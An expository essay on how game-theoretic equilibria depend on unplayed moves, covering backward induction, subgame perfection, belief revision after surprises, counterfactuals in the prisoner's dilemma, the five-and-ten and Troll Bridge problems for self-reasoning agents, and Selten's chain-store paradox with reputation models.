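# Unplayed moves in game theory: why equilibrium depends on what would happen off the path, and how beliefs should change after a surprise

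## Game trees, strategies and the branches that are never played

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which several people make choices and the result for each depends on everyone's choices, as in bargaining, auctions, price wars and chess. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern established the field with a 1944 book, and around 1950 John Nash introduced its central concept, equilibrium, which is a combination of plans, one per player, from which nobody gains by departing alone. An equilibrium serves as a prediction of what people will do. However, checking that a combination of plans is an equilibrium requires working out what would happen if somebody did something else, which nobody does while the equilibrium holds. The theory therefore depends heavily on moves that no one makes, and game theorists and philosophers still disagree about how to reason about them.

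### Ann and Bob

Ann and Bob play a game in which Ann moves first and either stops or passes. If she stops, the game ends, and she gets 2 and Bob gets 0. If she passes, Bob picks left, which gives Ann 3 and himself 0, or right, which gives each of them 1. Both know the rules and payoffs before they start.

Game theorists draw such a game as a tree. Each point where somebody has to move is a node, each available move is a branch, and the payoffs are at the tips. A payoff is a number that ranks an ending by everything the player cares about, which may include fairness or spite as well as money. If Bob wanted to please Ann, he would have different payoffs and so would be playing a different game.

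The usual way to solve a tree is backward induction, which starts at the end. Bob, if he ever gets to move, compares 0 with 1 and goes right. Ann can therefore treat Bob's node as an ending worth 1 to her, and since stopping gives her 2, she stops. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, treat backward induction as an algorithm for finite trees with any number of players. It starts at the nodes whose branches all lead to endings, chooses the best branch for whoever moves there, and replaces each node with the resulting payoffs. It repeats these steps until only the starting point is left. If two branches are tied for best, either can be chosen, so a game with ties can have several solutions.

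If Bob's payoff from left were 2 instead of 0, and every other payoff, including all of Ann's, stayed the same, Bob would go left. Passing would then be worth 3 to Ann, so she would pass. In the original game, Ann stops because Bob's payoff from left is 0, even though her stopping means that Bob never moves and that payoff is never reached.

Ann has to compare the payoffs at left and right to know that Bob will not go left. She therefore needs the payoffs at left even though Bob will not choose that branch. Without comparing the two, she would have no grounds for crossing off left rather than right.

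### Dominated moves

The same holds for dominance, the most common reason for ruling out a move. One strategy strictly dominates another if it pays the player more whatever the others do. Suppose Ann had a third option, leaving early, that paid her 1 whatever Bob did. Stopping pays her 2 whatever he does, so it strictly dominates leaving early, and no belief about Bob could make leaving early sensible. One strategy weakly dominates another if it never pays the player less and pays more in at least one case.

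Bob's two options in the original game show how little it can take for one option to weakly dominate another. The table lists the payoffs, with Ann's first.

| | Bob would go left | Bob would go right |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Ann passes | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann stops, Bob gets 0 either way. If she passes, right gives him 1 and left gives him 0. Right therefore weakly dominates left, but only because of the payoffs in the bottom row, which describes something Ann does not do. If left gave Bob 2 there instead of 0, left would weakly dominate right. A theorist therefore has to know what payoffs a move would have brought before deleting it as dominated. The same is true of leaving early, which would have dominated all of Ann's other options if it had given her 4.

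### Equilibrium as a list of claims

In Apt and Simon's notation, a combination of strategies s is a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative strategy s′ᵢ open to that player,

pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ pᵢ(s′ᵢ, s₋ᵢ).

Here pᵢ is player i's payoff, sᵢ is the strategy player i uses, and s₋ᵢ is everyone else's strategies. The left side is what player i gets, and the right side is what player i would get by switching while the others kept their strategies. Each alternative strategy has its own inequality, with a right side that is the payoff from a combination of strategies the players don't play.

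In the original game, stopping together with "right" is an equilibrium. Ann's inequality is 2 ≥ 1, where 1 is what she would get if she passed and Bob went right, although Bob's node is never reached. Bob's inequality is 0 ≥ 0, because his plan does not affect his payoff once Ann has stopped. If Bob would instead go left with probability q, passing would bring Ann 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q on average, which is no better than 2 as long as q is at most one half. The game therefore has a range of equilibria in which Ann stops, and they differ only in what Bob would have done.

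A point in the tree is on the path of an equilibrium if play reaches it with positive probability when everyone follows the equilibrium. It is off the path if play reaches it only through a deviation, a move that departs from the equilibrium. Bob's node is off the path in the original game but on it in the altered one.

The number of off-path claims can grow quickly. In the ultimatum game, one of Apt and Simon's examples, one player proposes to keep x per cent of some good, where x is a whole number from 0 to 100, and the other accepts or rejects. After a rejection, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer keeps 60 and the responder accepts. For this to be a Nash equilibrium, the responder must be ready to reject every proposal from 61 to 100, since accepting any of them would give the proposer a reason to ask for more. The equilibrium therefore depends on forty rejections that never take place,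 although an observer sees only one offer and one acceptance.

Each of those rejections would leave the responder worse off (except at 100, where he gets nothing either way), but Nash's definition allows them because planning to reject an offer that nobody makes does not reduce his payoff. The same problem arises in the altered version of Ann and Bob's game. Stopping together with "right" is a Nash equilibrium, with 2 ≥ 1 for Ann and 0 ≥ 0 for Bob, even though Bob would do better by going left if he got to move. Backward induction excludes that combination, as does subgame perfect equilibrium, a stricter concept from the German economist Reinhard Selten that also requires good choices after every deviation.

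### Why a strategy covers points it rules out

In game theory, a strategy specifies a choice at every node where the player could have to move. The responder in the ultimatum game has 101 such nodes, one per possible offer, and so 2^101 strategies, although any single play uses only one of those 101 choices. This makes sense because the responder cannot know in advance which offer will come. But a strategy must also include choices at nodes that the player's own earlier moves make unreachable.

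Suppose Bob's left now hands the move back to Ann instead of ending the game. She then either takes, for 3 to herself and 0 to Bob as before, or shares, for 2.5 to herself and 2 to Bob. Backward induction starts with Ann's last decision, where she would take because 3 is more than 2.5. Bob would then get 0 from going left, so he would go right, and Ann stops at the outset with her 2. Her full strategy is "stop, and take if Bob ever goes left". This is odd as a plan, because it includes a choice for a situation that her own decision to stop rules out.

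Still, the second half of Ann's strategy matters. If Bob could count on Ann to share, he would go left for 2 rather than right for 1, and Ann would pass and end up with 2.5. She gets only 2 because of what she would do at a point that her first move keeps the game from reaching. Once she stops, the second half doesn't affect the payoffs, since "stop and take" and "stop and share" lead to the same ending whatever Bob does. Apt and Simon think reduced strategies, which leave out moves that the player's own earlier choices rule out, deserve more attention. Backward induction needs those moves, though, because Bob's choice depends on what Ann would do next.

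Ariel Rubinstein (1991) concluded in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory* that theorists do not use "strategy" in the conventional sense of a plan of action. In his view, an equilibrium strategy describes a plan together with the considerations that make it optimal. On this reading, the word "take" in Ann's strategy describes what Bob believes about her, rather than an instruction she gives herself. Because that belief would lead Bob to go right, Ann's best move is to stop.

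This reading has awkward consequences. Ann does not choose her whole strategy, because part of it now describes Bob's beliefs. If there is a third player, Carol, the single word "take" has to stand for both Bob's belief and Carol's. The formalism therefore requires them to agree about how Ann would behave after abandoning her plan, although they have no shared experience on which to base that agreement. And a requirement that looks like a condition on Ann's conduct, such as that she would choose sensibly at every later node, becomes a condition on what the other players believe about her after she has done what they were sure she would not do.

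The economist Giacomo Bonanno (2022), in *Rational Play in Extensive-Form Games*, says that a choice at an unreached point could mean a plan the player made before the game, a fact about what the player would do, or a belief the opponents hold. He argues that treating it as a fact is problematic. On the standard philosophical account, due to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were the case, B would be the case" is true when B holds in the possible worlds most similar to ours in which A is true. Bonanno doubts that any general theory of rationality could determine which of the worlds where the unreached player does move is most similar to ours, and so what that player would do.

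Bonanno proposes to leave the question open. His models contain only the moves people make and the beliefs they hold when they make them. Ann believes that she will get 2 if she stops and 1 if she passes, which is enough to make stopping rational whether or not Bob would actually have gone right. Bonanno considers her beliefs while she is deliberating, when she still regards both options as open, so neither counts as contrary to fact. His models therefore need no claims about what players who never get to move would have done, but Ann's choice still depends on the payoff she expects from passing.

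### Zero divided by zero

So far each player has known exactly where they are in the tree, but often players don't. In a variant of the original game, Ann can pass through either a red door or a blue one, and Bob learns only that she has passed. Bob's two possible positions form an information set, a group of nodes that the player to move cannot tell apart. If left is better for him after red and right is better after blue, he needs to know how likely each door is.

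If Ann sometimes passes, Bob can use Bayes' rule to work out how likely each door is. Suppose she stops 80 per cent of the time, takes the red door 15 per cent of the time and the blue door 5 per cent. Bob gets to move 20 per cent of the time, so he should believe "red" with probability 0.15 / 0.20 = 0.75. In general, if U is the information set and V is part of it, the probability of V once play has reached U is P(V) / P(U).

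Now suppose that in equilibrium Ann is certain to stop. Then P(V) and P(U) are both 0, and the formula becomes 0 / 0. Written as a multiplication, the rule requires Bob's belief b in "red" to satisfy b × P(U) = P(V). This is now b × 0 = 0, which holds for every b between 0 and 1, so Bayes' rule allows Bob to be sure of red, sure of blue or anywhere in between. Theorists commonly respond by including beliefs at such points in the solution alongside the strategies. Igal Milchtaich (2026), in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, objects that these beliefs may be largely arbitrary, since they are never tested in play.

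In ordinary probability a gap of this kind does little harm, because one can ignore what happens in cases that have no chance of occurring. In a standard textbook, Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole held that events of probability zero are irrelevant to a lone decision maker, but that in a game what would happen after a different move is important. Ann's passing is an example, since it has probability zero because of what Bob would do if it happened. Stalnaker (1996), who quotes their remark in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, thinks the contrast is an accident of how people have formulated the two theories. He argues that anyone who deliberates, alone or in company, has to consider situations that he knows will never come about. He seems to be right about choosing, since a lone decision maker also has to put a value on the options she rejects. But a game adds a second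 person, who may find himself in the supposedly impossible situation and have to act there.

What would happen at a point off the path may therefore differ from what the players believe would happen there. The first is a matter of counterfactual conditionals, which state what would be the case if something false were true. Bonanno, in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner’s Dilemma*, illustrates the difference with two taps whose labels have been swapped. A woman who wants hot water would get it by turning the tap marked "cold", but she has no reason to believe this and sensibly turns the other one. Ann's decision to stop likewise depends on what she believes Bob would do, and Nash equilibrium adds the assumption that her belief is correct.

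The other question is what a player should believe when play reaches a point he thought it never would. Take the longer game, in which Ann can share at the end, and suppose that Bob was certain she would stop but sees her pass. If he now thinks she will share with probability p, his expected payoff is 2p from going left and 1 from going right, so he should go left if p is more than one half. Before the game he thought p was 0. Ann may have passed by mistake, in which case she will still take the 3 if she gets the chance, or Bob may have been wrong about what she wants. Backward induction keeps p at 0, as though he had learned nothing about her from her pass, and we can't use Bayes' rule to check whether that is reasonable.

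## The prisoner's dilemma: judging an option you know you will not take

Bayes' rule gave Bob no belief about which door Ann had used, because he had been certain that she would stop. The same problem can arise when a person thinks about her own choices. Suppose she values each option using the probability of each result given that she takes it. For an action she is certain not to take, that probability is again 0 / 0, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*. She then has no value for the options she has ruled out, although she needs those values to explain why she ruled them out.

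The prisoner's dilemma is a simple game in which it matters how you judge an option you know you will not take. Ann and Bob each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. In each pair of payoffs, Ann's comes first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Bob cooperates, Ann gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating for her, and the same holds for Bob, so both defect and get 1, although each would get 2 if both cooperated. If Ann is rational and knows it, she knows before she acts that she will defect. But defecting is rational only because cooperating would give her less, so her reason for defecting depends on what would happen if she made a move she knows she will not make.

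### What "if I cooperate" means

In elementary logic, "if P then Q" is a material conditional, which is false only when P is true and Q is false. Ann does not cooperate, so "if I cooperate, I get 100" is true, and so is "if I cooperate, I lose 100". Both are vacuously true, meaning they are true only because the "if" part is false. They are useless for judging her choice, since the first implies that defecting is a mistake and the second implies that it is wise. If Ann had cooperated, "if I defect, I lose 100" would have been true, so she could have defended cooperating in the same way.

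Stalnaker and Lewis's account of counterfactuals avoids this. A model of the game contains a set of states, each specifying what both players do, and a selection function that takes a state and a condition and returns the closest states in which the condition holds. If the condition already holds, the closest state is the one we started from. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest state, while Lewis allowed several. To evaluate "if I cooperated, I would get 100", we look at the closest states where Ann cooperates. The rules and payoffs are the same there, so she gets either 2 or 0, and the claim is false even though she never cooperates.

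Whether she would get 2 or 0 depends on what Bob does in those states, and the theory leaves open which states are closest. Bonanno observes that some background fact usually has to change along with the choice. Ann defects because of her payoffs and beliefs. If we suppose that she cooperates but keep both fixed, we are imagining an irrational Ann. To keep her rational, we have to change her payoffs or what she believes about the connection between Bob's choice and hers. Bonanno illustrates this with a comic strip in which a father asks his son whether he would jump off a bridge if all his friends did. The son says he probably would, because it is more likely that the bridge is on fire than that all his friends, many of them sensible and afraid of heights, went mad at once.

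### Holding Bob's choice fixed

The dominance argument compares 3 with 2 and 1 with 0. Both comparisons stay within one column of the table, so they assume that Bob does the same thing whether Ann cooperates or defects. To see how much depends on this, let p be the probability that Bob cooperates if Ann does, and q the probability that he cooperates if she defects. Cooperating is worth 2p to her, and defecting is worth 3q + (1 − q) = 1 + 2q. She does better by cooperating when

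p − q > 1/2.

If Bob's choice stays fixed, p equals q and the condition can never hold. If Ann is sure that Bob will do whatever she does, p is 1 and q is 0, and she should cooperate because she then gets 2 instead of 1.

It is harder than it looks to show that this last belief is irrational. Bonanno starts by defining a choice as rational if it is optimal given the person's preferences and beliefs. In 2011 some followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping sold their homes because they believed that God would take his chosen people up to heaven on 21 May. Their choice was rational by this definition, and so is Ann's if she believes that Bob will match her. An objection to either choice therefore has to be an objection to the belief behind it.

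Game theorists usually require independence, meaning that when a player supposes she plays something else, she must consider possible exactly the same choices by the others as before. The economist Robert Aumann assumed this without stating it in his influential 1987 definition of rationality, where he evaluated a player's alternatives using the beliefs she has while playing her actual strategy. Oliver Board (whose 2006 paper Bonanno discusses) instead counted a player as rational if she does not believe that another strategy would give her a higher payoff, given what she thinks the others would do if she played it. He proved that his definition and Aumann's coincide exactly when players believe in independence.

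Bonanno constructs a model in which Ann satisfies Board's definition and cooperates. She believes that Bob is cooperating and that he would defect if she did, so she expects 1 from defecting. She is wrong, because Bob would have cooperated anyway and defecting would have brought her 3. Her choice is still rational, just as it is rational to avoid a tap marked "cold" when you want hot water and don't know that the labels have been swapped.

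### Players who give themselves away

Ann's belief would be reasonable if Bob could tell what she was about to do. In *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, Halpern and Pass (2018) describe two firms, each deciding whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain r, and being sued costs a larger amount p. Each firm discusses its plans with its board, and somebody may leak them. If a firm believes that a plan to sue would leak with probability ε and that the other firm would then sue too, it does better not to sue when pε > r. Halpern and Pass suggest that the same may apply to individuals, since a person planning to defect may look guilty.

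With r = 1, p = 2 and 2 added to every payoff, the firms' game has the same payoffs as Ann and Bob's. Suppose Ann expects Bob to cooperate unless he notices that she has switched to defecting, in which case he will defect too. If b is the probability that he notices, defecting is worth b × 1 + (1 − b) × 3 = 3 − 2b to her. Cooperating is worth 2, so it is better when b is more than 1/2. In general the threshold is r/p, so if being sued cost a hundred times what suing brings in, a leak probability just above 1 per cent would be enough to deter a firm from suing.

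Halpern and Pass also work out which strategies players could choose if everyone is rational, everyone believes that the others would remain rational even if he switched strategies, and so on through every further level of belief. They prove that these are the strategies left after repeatedly removing any strategy whose best payoff is below the worst payoff of some alternative. Cooperating is not removed, because it can bring 2 while defecting can bring as little as 1. If they also assume that one player's switch leaves the others' strategies and beliefs unchanged, only defecting remains.

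One reply is that Halpern and Pass have changed the game. The philosopher William Harper held that causal independence between the players' choices is part of what a payoff table represents, and Stalnaker agreed. The table gives Bob two strategies, but a Bob who cooperates unless he catches Ann defecting has a third. Ann's cooperation is unsurprising in a larger game that includes this strategy, as it is in repeated play, where Bob can punish her in a later round. Halpern and Pass considered writing out the larger game but decided against it, because they would have had to specify the probability of each leak and how players respond to leaks and to mere suspicion. Players could also react to news of each other's reactions without limit, which would make their strategies infinite. The reply still seems right about leaks, because these difficulties do not show that the small table accurately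 describes two firms with leaky boards.

However, Ann can also believe that Bob's choice is correlated with hers although neither affects the other, for instance because they are identical twins. Aumann similarly allowed that if two players went to the same business school, a third who does not know what the school teaches may reasonably expect them to act alike. Stalnaker noted in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games* that news of one player's choice can be evidence about another's even if neither could have influenced the other. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn has proposed a solution concept, dependency equilibrium, in which the players treat their choices as effects of a common cause, and mutual cooperation is one such equilibrium of this game. Bonanno concludes that Ann's belief may be far-fetched without being irrational.

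In causal decision theory, an agent values an option by what it would bring about. Ann's choice does not affect her twin's, so on this view she should defect. In evidential decision theory, she values an option by what she should expect on learning that she had taken it, so p and q are ordinary conditional probabilities and she may do better to cooperate. But once she is certain which option she will take, the probability conditional on taking the other is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

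### Can Ann predict her own choice?

The philosopher Isaac Levi denied that Ann could be certain of her choice while she is still making it. His slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction," covers two theses. The weak thesis is that a person who is choosing must regard each of her options as a serious possibility. The strong thesis is that she should not assign any probabilities to them. On either thesis, Ann never has to evaluate an option she is certain to reject. As in Bonanno's models, both options are still open while she deliberates, so she can ask "what will I get if I cooperate?" instead of "what would I have got if I had cooperated?" Levi applied the theses only to the choice a person is making now. She may predict what she will do next week, or at a later node of a game tree, much as she would predict what somebody else will do.

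*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi 2007) uses a bet to argue for the strong thesis. Suppose Ann expects Bob to defect, so that defecting is worth 1 to her and cooperating 0, and somebody offers her a bet that pays 1 if she defects. She can take or refuse the bet with either choice. If the bet costs C, defecting and taking it is worth 1 + 1 − C, which beats the other three options whenever C is less than 1. She should therefore pay anything up to 1 for the bet. If the price she will pay measures her probability, she is certain that she will defect. By the weak thesis, cooperating is then no longer an option for her. The same reasoning applies to any choice, so only the best options would ever be available, and principles of rational choice would never rule anything out. Levi avoids this result by denying that she can assign probabilities to her options.

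Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, objects that Levi has shown only that Ann would take the bet in combination with defecting. A motorist stuck behind a slow lorry may be willing to swerve and accelerate, but unwilling to accelerate if he doubts that he will swerve. Likewise, if Ann has any doubt that she will defect, she should not pay nearly 1 for a bet that pays 1. Levi answers that this doubt has no place in the example. If Ann controls both the bet and the choice, she can choose the combination. If she considers the bet on its own, as though someone else would decide whether she defects, she is predicting her choice rather than deliberating about it.

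Levi's reply answers the example, but Rabinowicz also questions the use of bets as a measure. A bet on Ann's own action gives her a new reason to perform it, so offering the bet changes the probability it is supposed to reveal. He suggests that she instead commit to a bet with prize S and price C without knowing whether she will buy or sell it. If P is her probability of defecting, buying is worth PS − C on average and selling C − PS. If she has no idea which it will be and goes by the worse case, she will accept only when P = C/S. The bets she accepts then reveal her probability without giving her a new reason to act either way, though Rabinowicz admits that people are rarely completely uncertain about which side of a bet they will be asked to take.

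Spohn argued more simply that such probabilities are useless, because a person picks the option she likes most however likely she was to pick it. Rabinowicz replies that Ann may have had good evidence yesterday about what she would do today, and that starting to deliberate does not refute it. Low probabilities may also help her identify unattractive options that are not worth much thought. Alan Hájek lists further uses in *Deliberation welcomes prediction* (2016), while Liu and Price, in *Heart of DARCness*, attribute part of the disagreement to different meanings of "credence", the philosophers' word for a degree of belief. Levi accepts that a person can have probabilities for her options without contradicting herself, but holds that they are useless for choosing. He has a good case on that narrower point, since how likely Ann thinks she is to defect should not affect the payoff she expects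 from cooperating.

The source of Ann's certainty matters too. In an example from *Prediction and Decision* (2026), you let neuroscientists implant a chip that controls your thoughts and behaviour. They say they will send you for a walk at lunchtime, and you believe them, so you predict that you will walk. Someone who decides to go for a walk also expects to walk, but her expectation rests on her reasons for walking, not on evidence of what is likely. Ann's knowledge that she will defect is usually of this second kind, because it rests on her having found cooperating worse. If she then used it as a premise to work out the payoff from cooperating, her reasoning would be circular.

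### Taking five dollars when ten is on offer

A computer program can get caught in this circle without making a logical error. Demski and Garrabrant introduce the difficulty with the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent whose only goal is money can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. The agent is a program that can read its own code and the code of its surroundings. The surroundings are a second program, which pays 5 if the agent takes the five and 10 if it takes the ten. The agent spends a long time looking for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the five, I get x, and if I take the ten, I get y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, it takes the five. Otherwise it takes the ten.

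The "if" in these sentences is the material conditional, and if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the five, though one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the ten. To see why, let P be the sentence "if I take the five, I get 5, and if I take the ten, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of P. The agent will find it if it searches for long enough.
2. Since 5 is greater than 0, the agent will then take the five.
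3. It gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It does not take the ten, so the second half is vacuously true.
4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it can examine its own code.

So far this shows only what would follow if a proof of P existed. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, supplies the proof. For any sentence P, if a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself. In symbols, with □ for "is provable",

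□(□P → P) → □P.

Step 4 is exactly what the theorem needs. P is therefore provable, and the agent finds the proof and takes the five.

The agent's theorems are all true. "If I take the ten, I get 0" is true only because the agent does not take the ten, just as Ann's "if I cooperate, I get 100" is true only because she does not cooperate. Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of such a statement a spurious proof. More thinking does not correct the problem, and because the agent does not take the ten, it never sees what the ten would have paid.

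Searching in a different order helps only sometimes. An agent that looks for short proofs first will find that taking the ten pays 10, because the second program is simple. But if someone replaces that program with one that behaves identically but is harder to analyse, the spurious proof can be shorter.

An agent that is somewhat uncertain about its own actions avoids the 0 / 0, but it can still have absurd expectations. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always goes left and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to be disastrous because it would be insane if it did so, and it goes left only for that reason. Occasional random choices give an agent experience of the other option, but the results may mislead it. A security guard who steals once at random may escape punishment, but if he had a settled policy of stealing, an interviewer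 who could read his character would not hire him.

A more direct remedy is to make the agent take any action that it can prove it will not take. Benson-Tilsen's *UDT with Known Search Order* (2014) credits this rule to Vladimir Nesov. (UDT is updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a whole policy for responding to what it might observe.) Before considering the consequences of its actions, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take the ten, and if it finds one, it takes the ten. That would make the proof's conclusion false, so if the agent's formal system proves only truths, no such proof exists. The agent therefore cannot reach "if I take the ten, I get 0" by first proving that it will leave the ten alone. Benson-Tilsen proves that, within the class of agents he studies, this kind of strategy, called playing chicken with the universe, is the only way to guarantee the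 best available result.

Under this rule, the agent cannot exclude any of its options in advance, which is close to Levi's weak thesis. Benson-Tilsen finds this unsatisfactory, because the agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, and it is unclear whether an agent able to rewrite its code would keep the rule.

The rule can also cause a new failure, which Abram Demski describes in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay where it is for 0. A troll will blow up the bridge, for a payoff of −10, only if the agent crosses because of the rule, having given crossing probability zero. When the rule does not apply, the agent compares expected payoffs, and it gives probability 1 to whatever it can prove. Suppose it can prove that crossing leads to −10. If it still crosses, the rule must be the reason, so the troll blows up the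 bridge. The agent can therefore prove that if "crossing leads to −10" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, it can then prove the statement itself, so it stays put, certain that the bridge would have exploded.

But if the agent's logic is consistent, the rule never applies, and the agent could have crossed safely. It would still refuse if it stood to lose only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, because it does not weigh the risk at all. Demski calls this a catch-22, because agents without the rule fall for spurious proofs like the one about the ten, while agents with it can fall for the one about the bridge.

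He suggests that the solution may be a full theory of logical counterfactuals, which would cover what would happen if a provably false statement were true. The nearest-world account does not provide one. Ann could have cooperated, so there are possible worlds in which she does. But a program with fixed code and input returns the same output in every possible world.

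## The market-entry game: threats that never have to be carried out

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann had to value an option of her own that she was sure to reject, whereas in the market-entry game a player has to judge how someone else would respond to a move she may never make. Reinhard Selten used the game to study firms that threaten newcomers with price wars. A chain store has a branch in a town, and a local trader, the entrant, decides whether to open a competing shop. If she does, the chain either accommodates her by sharing the market or fights her with prices so low that both suffer. The entrant's payoffs come first.

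| | Chain would fight | Chain would accommodate |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 1, 5 | 1, 5 |
| Entrant enters | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Leaving aside strategies that involve chance, the game has two Nash equilibria. In one, the trader enters and the chain accommodates. She gets 2 instead of the 1 she would get by staying out, and the chain gets 2 instead of the 0 it would get by fighting. In the other, she stays out because the chain plans to fight. She gets 1 instead of the 0 she would get by entering. Fighting would lower the chain's payoff by 2 if she entered, but as long as she stays out, the chain gets 5 whether it plans to fight or accommodate.

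Accommodating weakly dominates fighting, since it gives the chain the same payoff if the trader stays out and 2 more if she enters. Suppose she enters with a small probability e, perhaps by mistake. The chain then expects 5(1 − e) + 2e from accommodating and 5(1 − e) from fighting. Accommodating is better by 2e, so even the slightest chance of entry would lead the chain to abandon its plan to fight. Selten later built a general theory on such mistakes, or trembles.

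### Credible threats

A threat is credible if the player who makes it would want to carry it out when the time came. The chain's threat is not credible, because once the entrant has opened her shop, the chain would have to take 0 instead of 2 to carry it out. A credible threat may also never be carried out, because it deters entry. An observer who sees the entrant stay out cannot tell from that alone which kind of threat she faced.

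Subgame perfect equilibrium excludes threats that are not credible. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, defines a subgame as a node that no player can confuse with another, together with everything that follows it and the payoffs at the end. A subgame perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the whole game whose strategies also form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame. The entry game has two subgames, the whole game and the part after the trader enters. Only the chain moves in the second, and fighting is not its best choice, so "stay out, fight" is not subgame perfect. Backward induction gives the same result. The chain would accommodate, so the trader enters and gets 2 rather than the 1 it would get by staying out.

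According to Econlib, an online economics library, Selten introduced subgame perfection in 1965 and later said he had not expected people to quote the article almost exclusively for that definition. The reasoning supported what the Chicago School economist John McGee had argued in 1958, that a price war would hurt an established firm more than coming to terms with its new rival. The US Supreme Court also said in 1986 that firms seldom try to drive out rivals by predatory pricing and succeed even less often.

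The chain could make its threat credible by changing its payoffs in advance. Suppose it signs a public contract to pay a third party 3 if it ever accommodates an entrant. Accommodating would then bring it 2 − 3 = −1 and fighting would bring 0, so it would fight. The trader stays out, and the chain gets 5 without fighting or paying the 3. If a theorist thinks a firm can bind itself this way, Rasmusen recommends adding the commitment to the tree as an earlier move. Accepting Nash equilibria that are not subgame perfect would instead let every player make any threat, even one they had no means of committing to.

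### Twenty towns

A chain with other towns to protect might seem likely to fight. Selten's *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published in a journal in 1978, gives the chain branches in 20 towns. A different trader in each town decides in turn whether to enter. Everyone sees what happened in the earlier towns, and the chain wants the largest total payoff. If all 20 traders stay out, it gets 20 × 5 = 100.

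Backward induction starts in the last town. The chain has no later traders to deter there, so it accommodates, and the last trader enters. In town 19, fighting would lower the chain's payoff by 2 and could not change what happens in town 20, so the chain accommodates there too. The same argument applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 traders enter, and the chain never fights and earns a total of 20 × 2 = 40.

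"Never enter, always fight" is also a Nash equilibrium of the 20-town game, and it gives the chain its maximum of 100. It is not subgame perfect, because it has the chain fight in town 20 if anyone enters there, which the chain would not want to do. Subgame perfection requires the chain to accommodate after every history, even one in which it has already fought 19 times. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that a trader who has seen the chain fight every previous entrant must therefore remain certain that it will accommodate her. Backward induction required the same of Bob in the longer game with Ann, where he had to keep believing that she would take the 3 even after she had surprised him by passing.

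Selten accepted the logic of the induction but wrote that, as the chain, he would try deterrence. He would fight any entrant in the first 17 towns and decide later what to do in the last three. If the threat kept everyone out of the first 17 towns and the chain accommodated in the other three, it would get 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91. Deterrence can beat accommodation even if it fails at first. In an example from Trockel (1986), *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited*, the first seven traders enter and the chain fights them all, earning nothing. If this keeps the next nine traders out, the chain has 45 with four towns still to come, already more than the 40 it would get by always accommodating.

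The conflict between this plausible plan and the induction is the chain-store paradox. Selten explained it by limits on human rationality. He proposed that people make decisions at different levels, from routine up to careful reasoning, and may not act on the rational solution even when they understand it. On this view, the induction correctly describes perfectly rational players but is a poor guide to how actual people play. The centipede game raises the question of whether the induction is correct even for perfectly rational players.

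### How a small doubt makes the threat credible

The induction also relies on every trader being certain of the chain's payoffs. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players instead assign probabilities to all the later choices in a game, as a lone decision maker would, and work backward from those. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, credit him with tracing the paradox to this missing uncertainty. In their model, the traders give a small probability p to the chain being "strong", meaning that it gets more from fighting an entrant (2 in Selten's units) than from accommodating her (0). A "weak" chain has the original payoffs. The chain knows which type it is, but the traders can learn this only from what it does.

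In the last town, a strong chain fights and a weak one accommodates. The trader's expected payoff from entering is therefore 2(1 − p), and she stays out if p is more than 1/2.

Now suppose that two towns are left and the first of the two traders has entered. If the weak chain accommodates her, it reveals that it is weak, so the last trader enters as well and the chain gets 2 + 2 = 4. If it fights and this keeps the last trader out, it gets 0 + 5 = 5. When p is above 1/2, it always fights, because the last trader will still think it is probably strong. When p is below 1/2, two simple plans fail:

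- If the weak chain always fought, a fight would tell the last trader nothing. She would still think p was below 1/2 and enter, so the fight would be wasted.
- If it never fought, a fight would prove that the chain was strong. The last trader would stay out after a fight, so the weak chain would do better by fighting.

In equilibrium, the weak chain therefore fights with some probability y in between, chosen so that a fight raises the last trader's belief to exactly 1/2. By Bayes' rule this requires

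p / (p + (1 − p)y) = 1/2,

so (1 − p)y = p. At a belief of 1/2 the last trader is indifferent, and she stays out two times in three. The weak chain then expects 0 + (2/3 × 5) + (1/3 × 2) = 4 from fighting, the same as from accommodating, so it is willing to randomise.

The trader with two towns left expects a fight with probability p + (1 − p)y = 2p. She stays out if this is more than 1/2, so a p above 1/4 deters her, while the last trader stays out only if p is above 1/2. With three towns left, the probability of a fight is 4p and the threshold falls to 1/8. Each extra town halves the p needed to keep a trader out.

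| Towns left, including this one | The trader stays out if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/8 |
| 4 | 1/16 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 |

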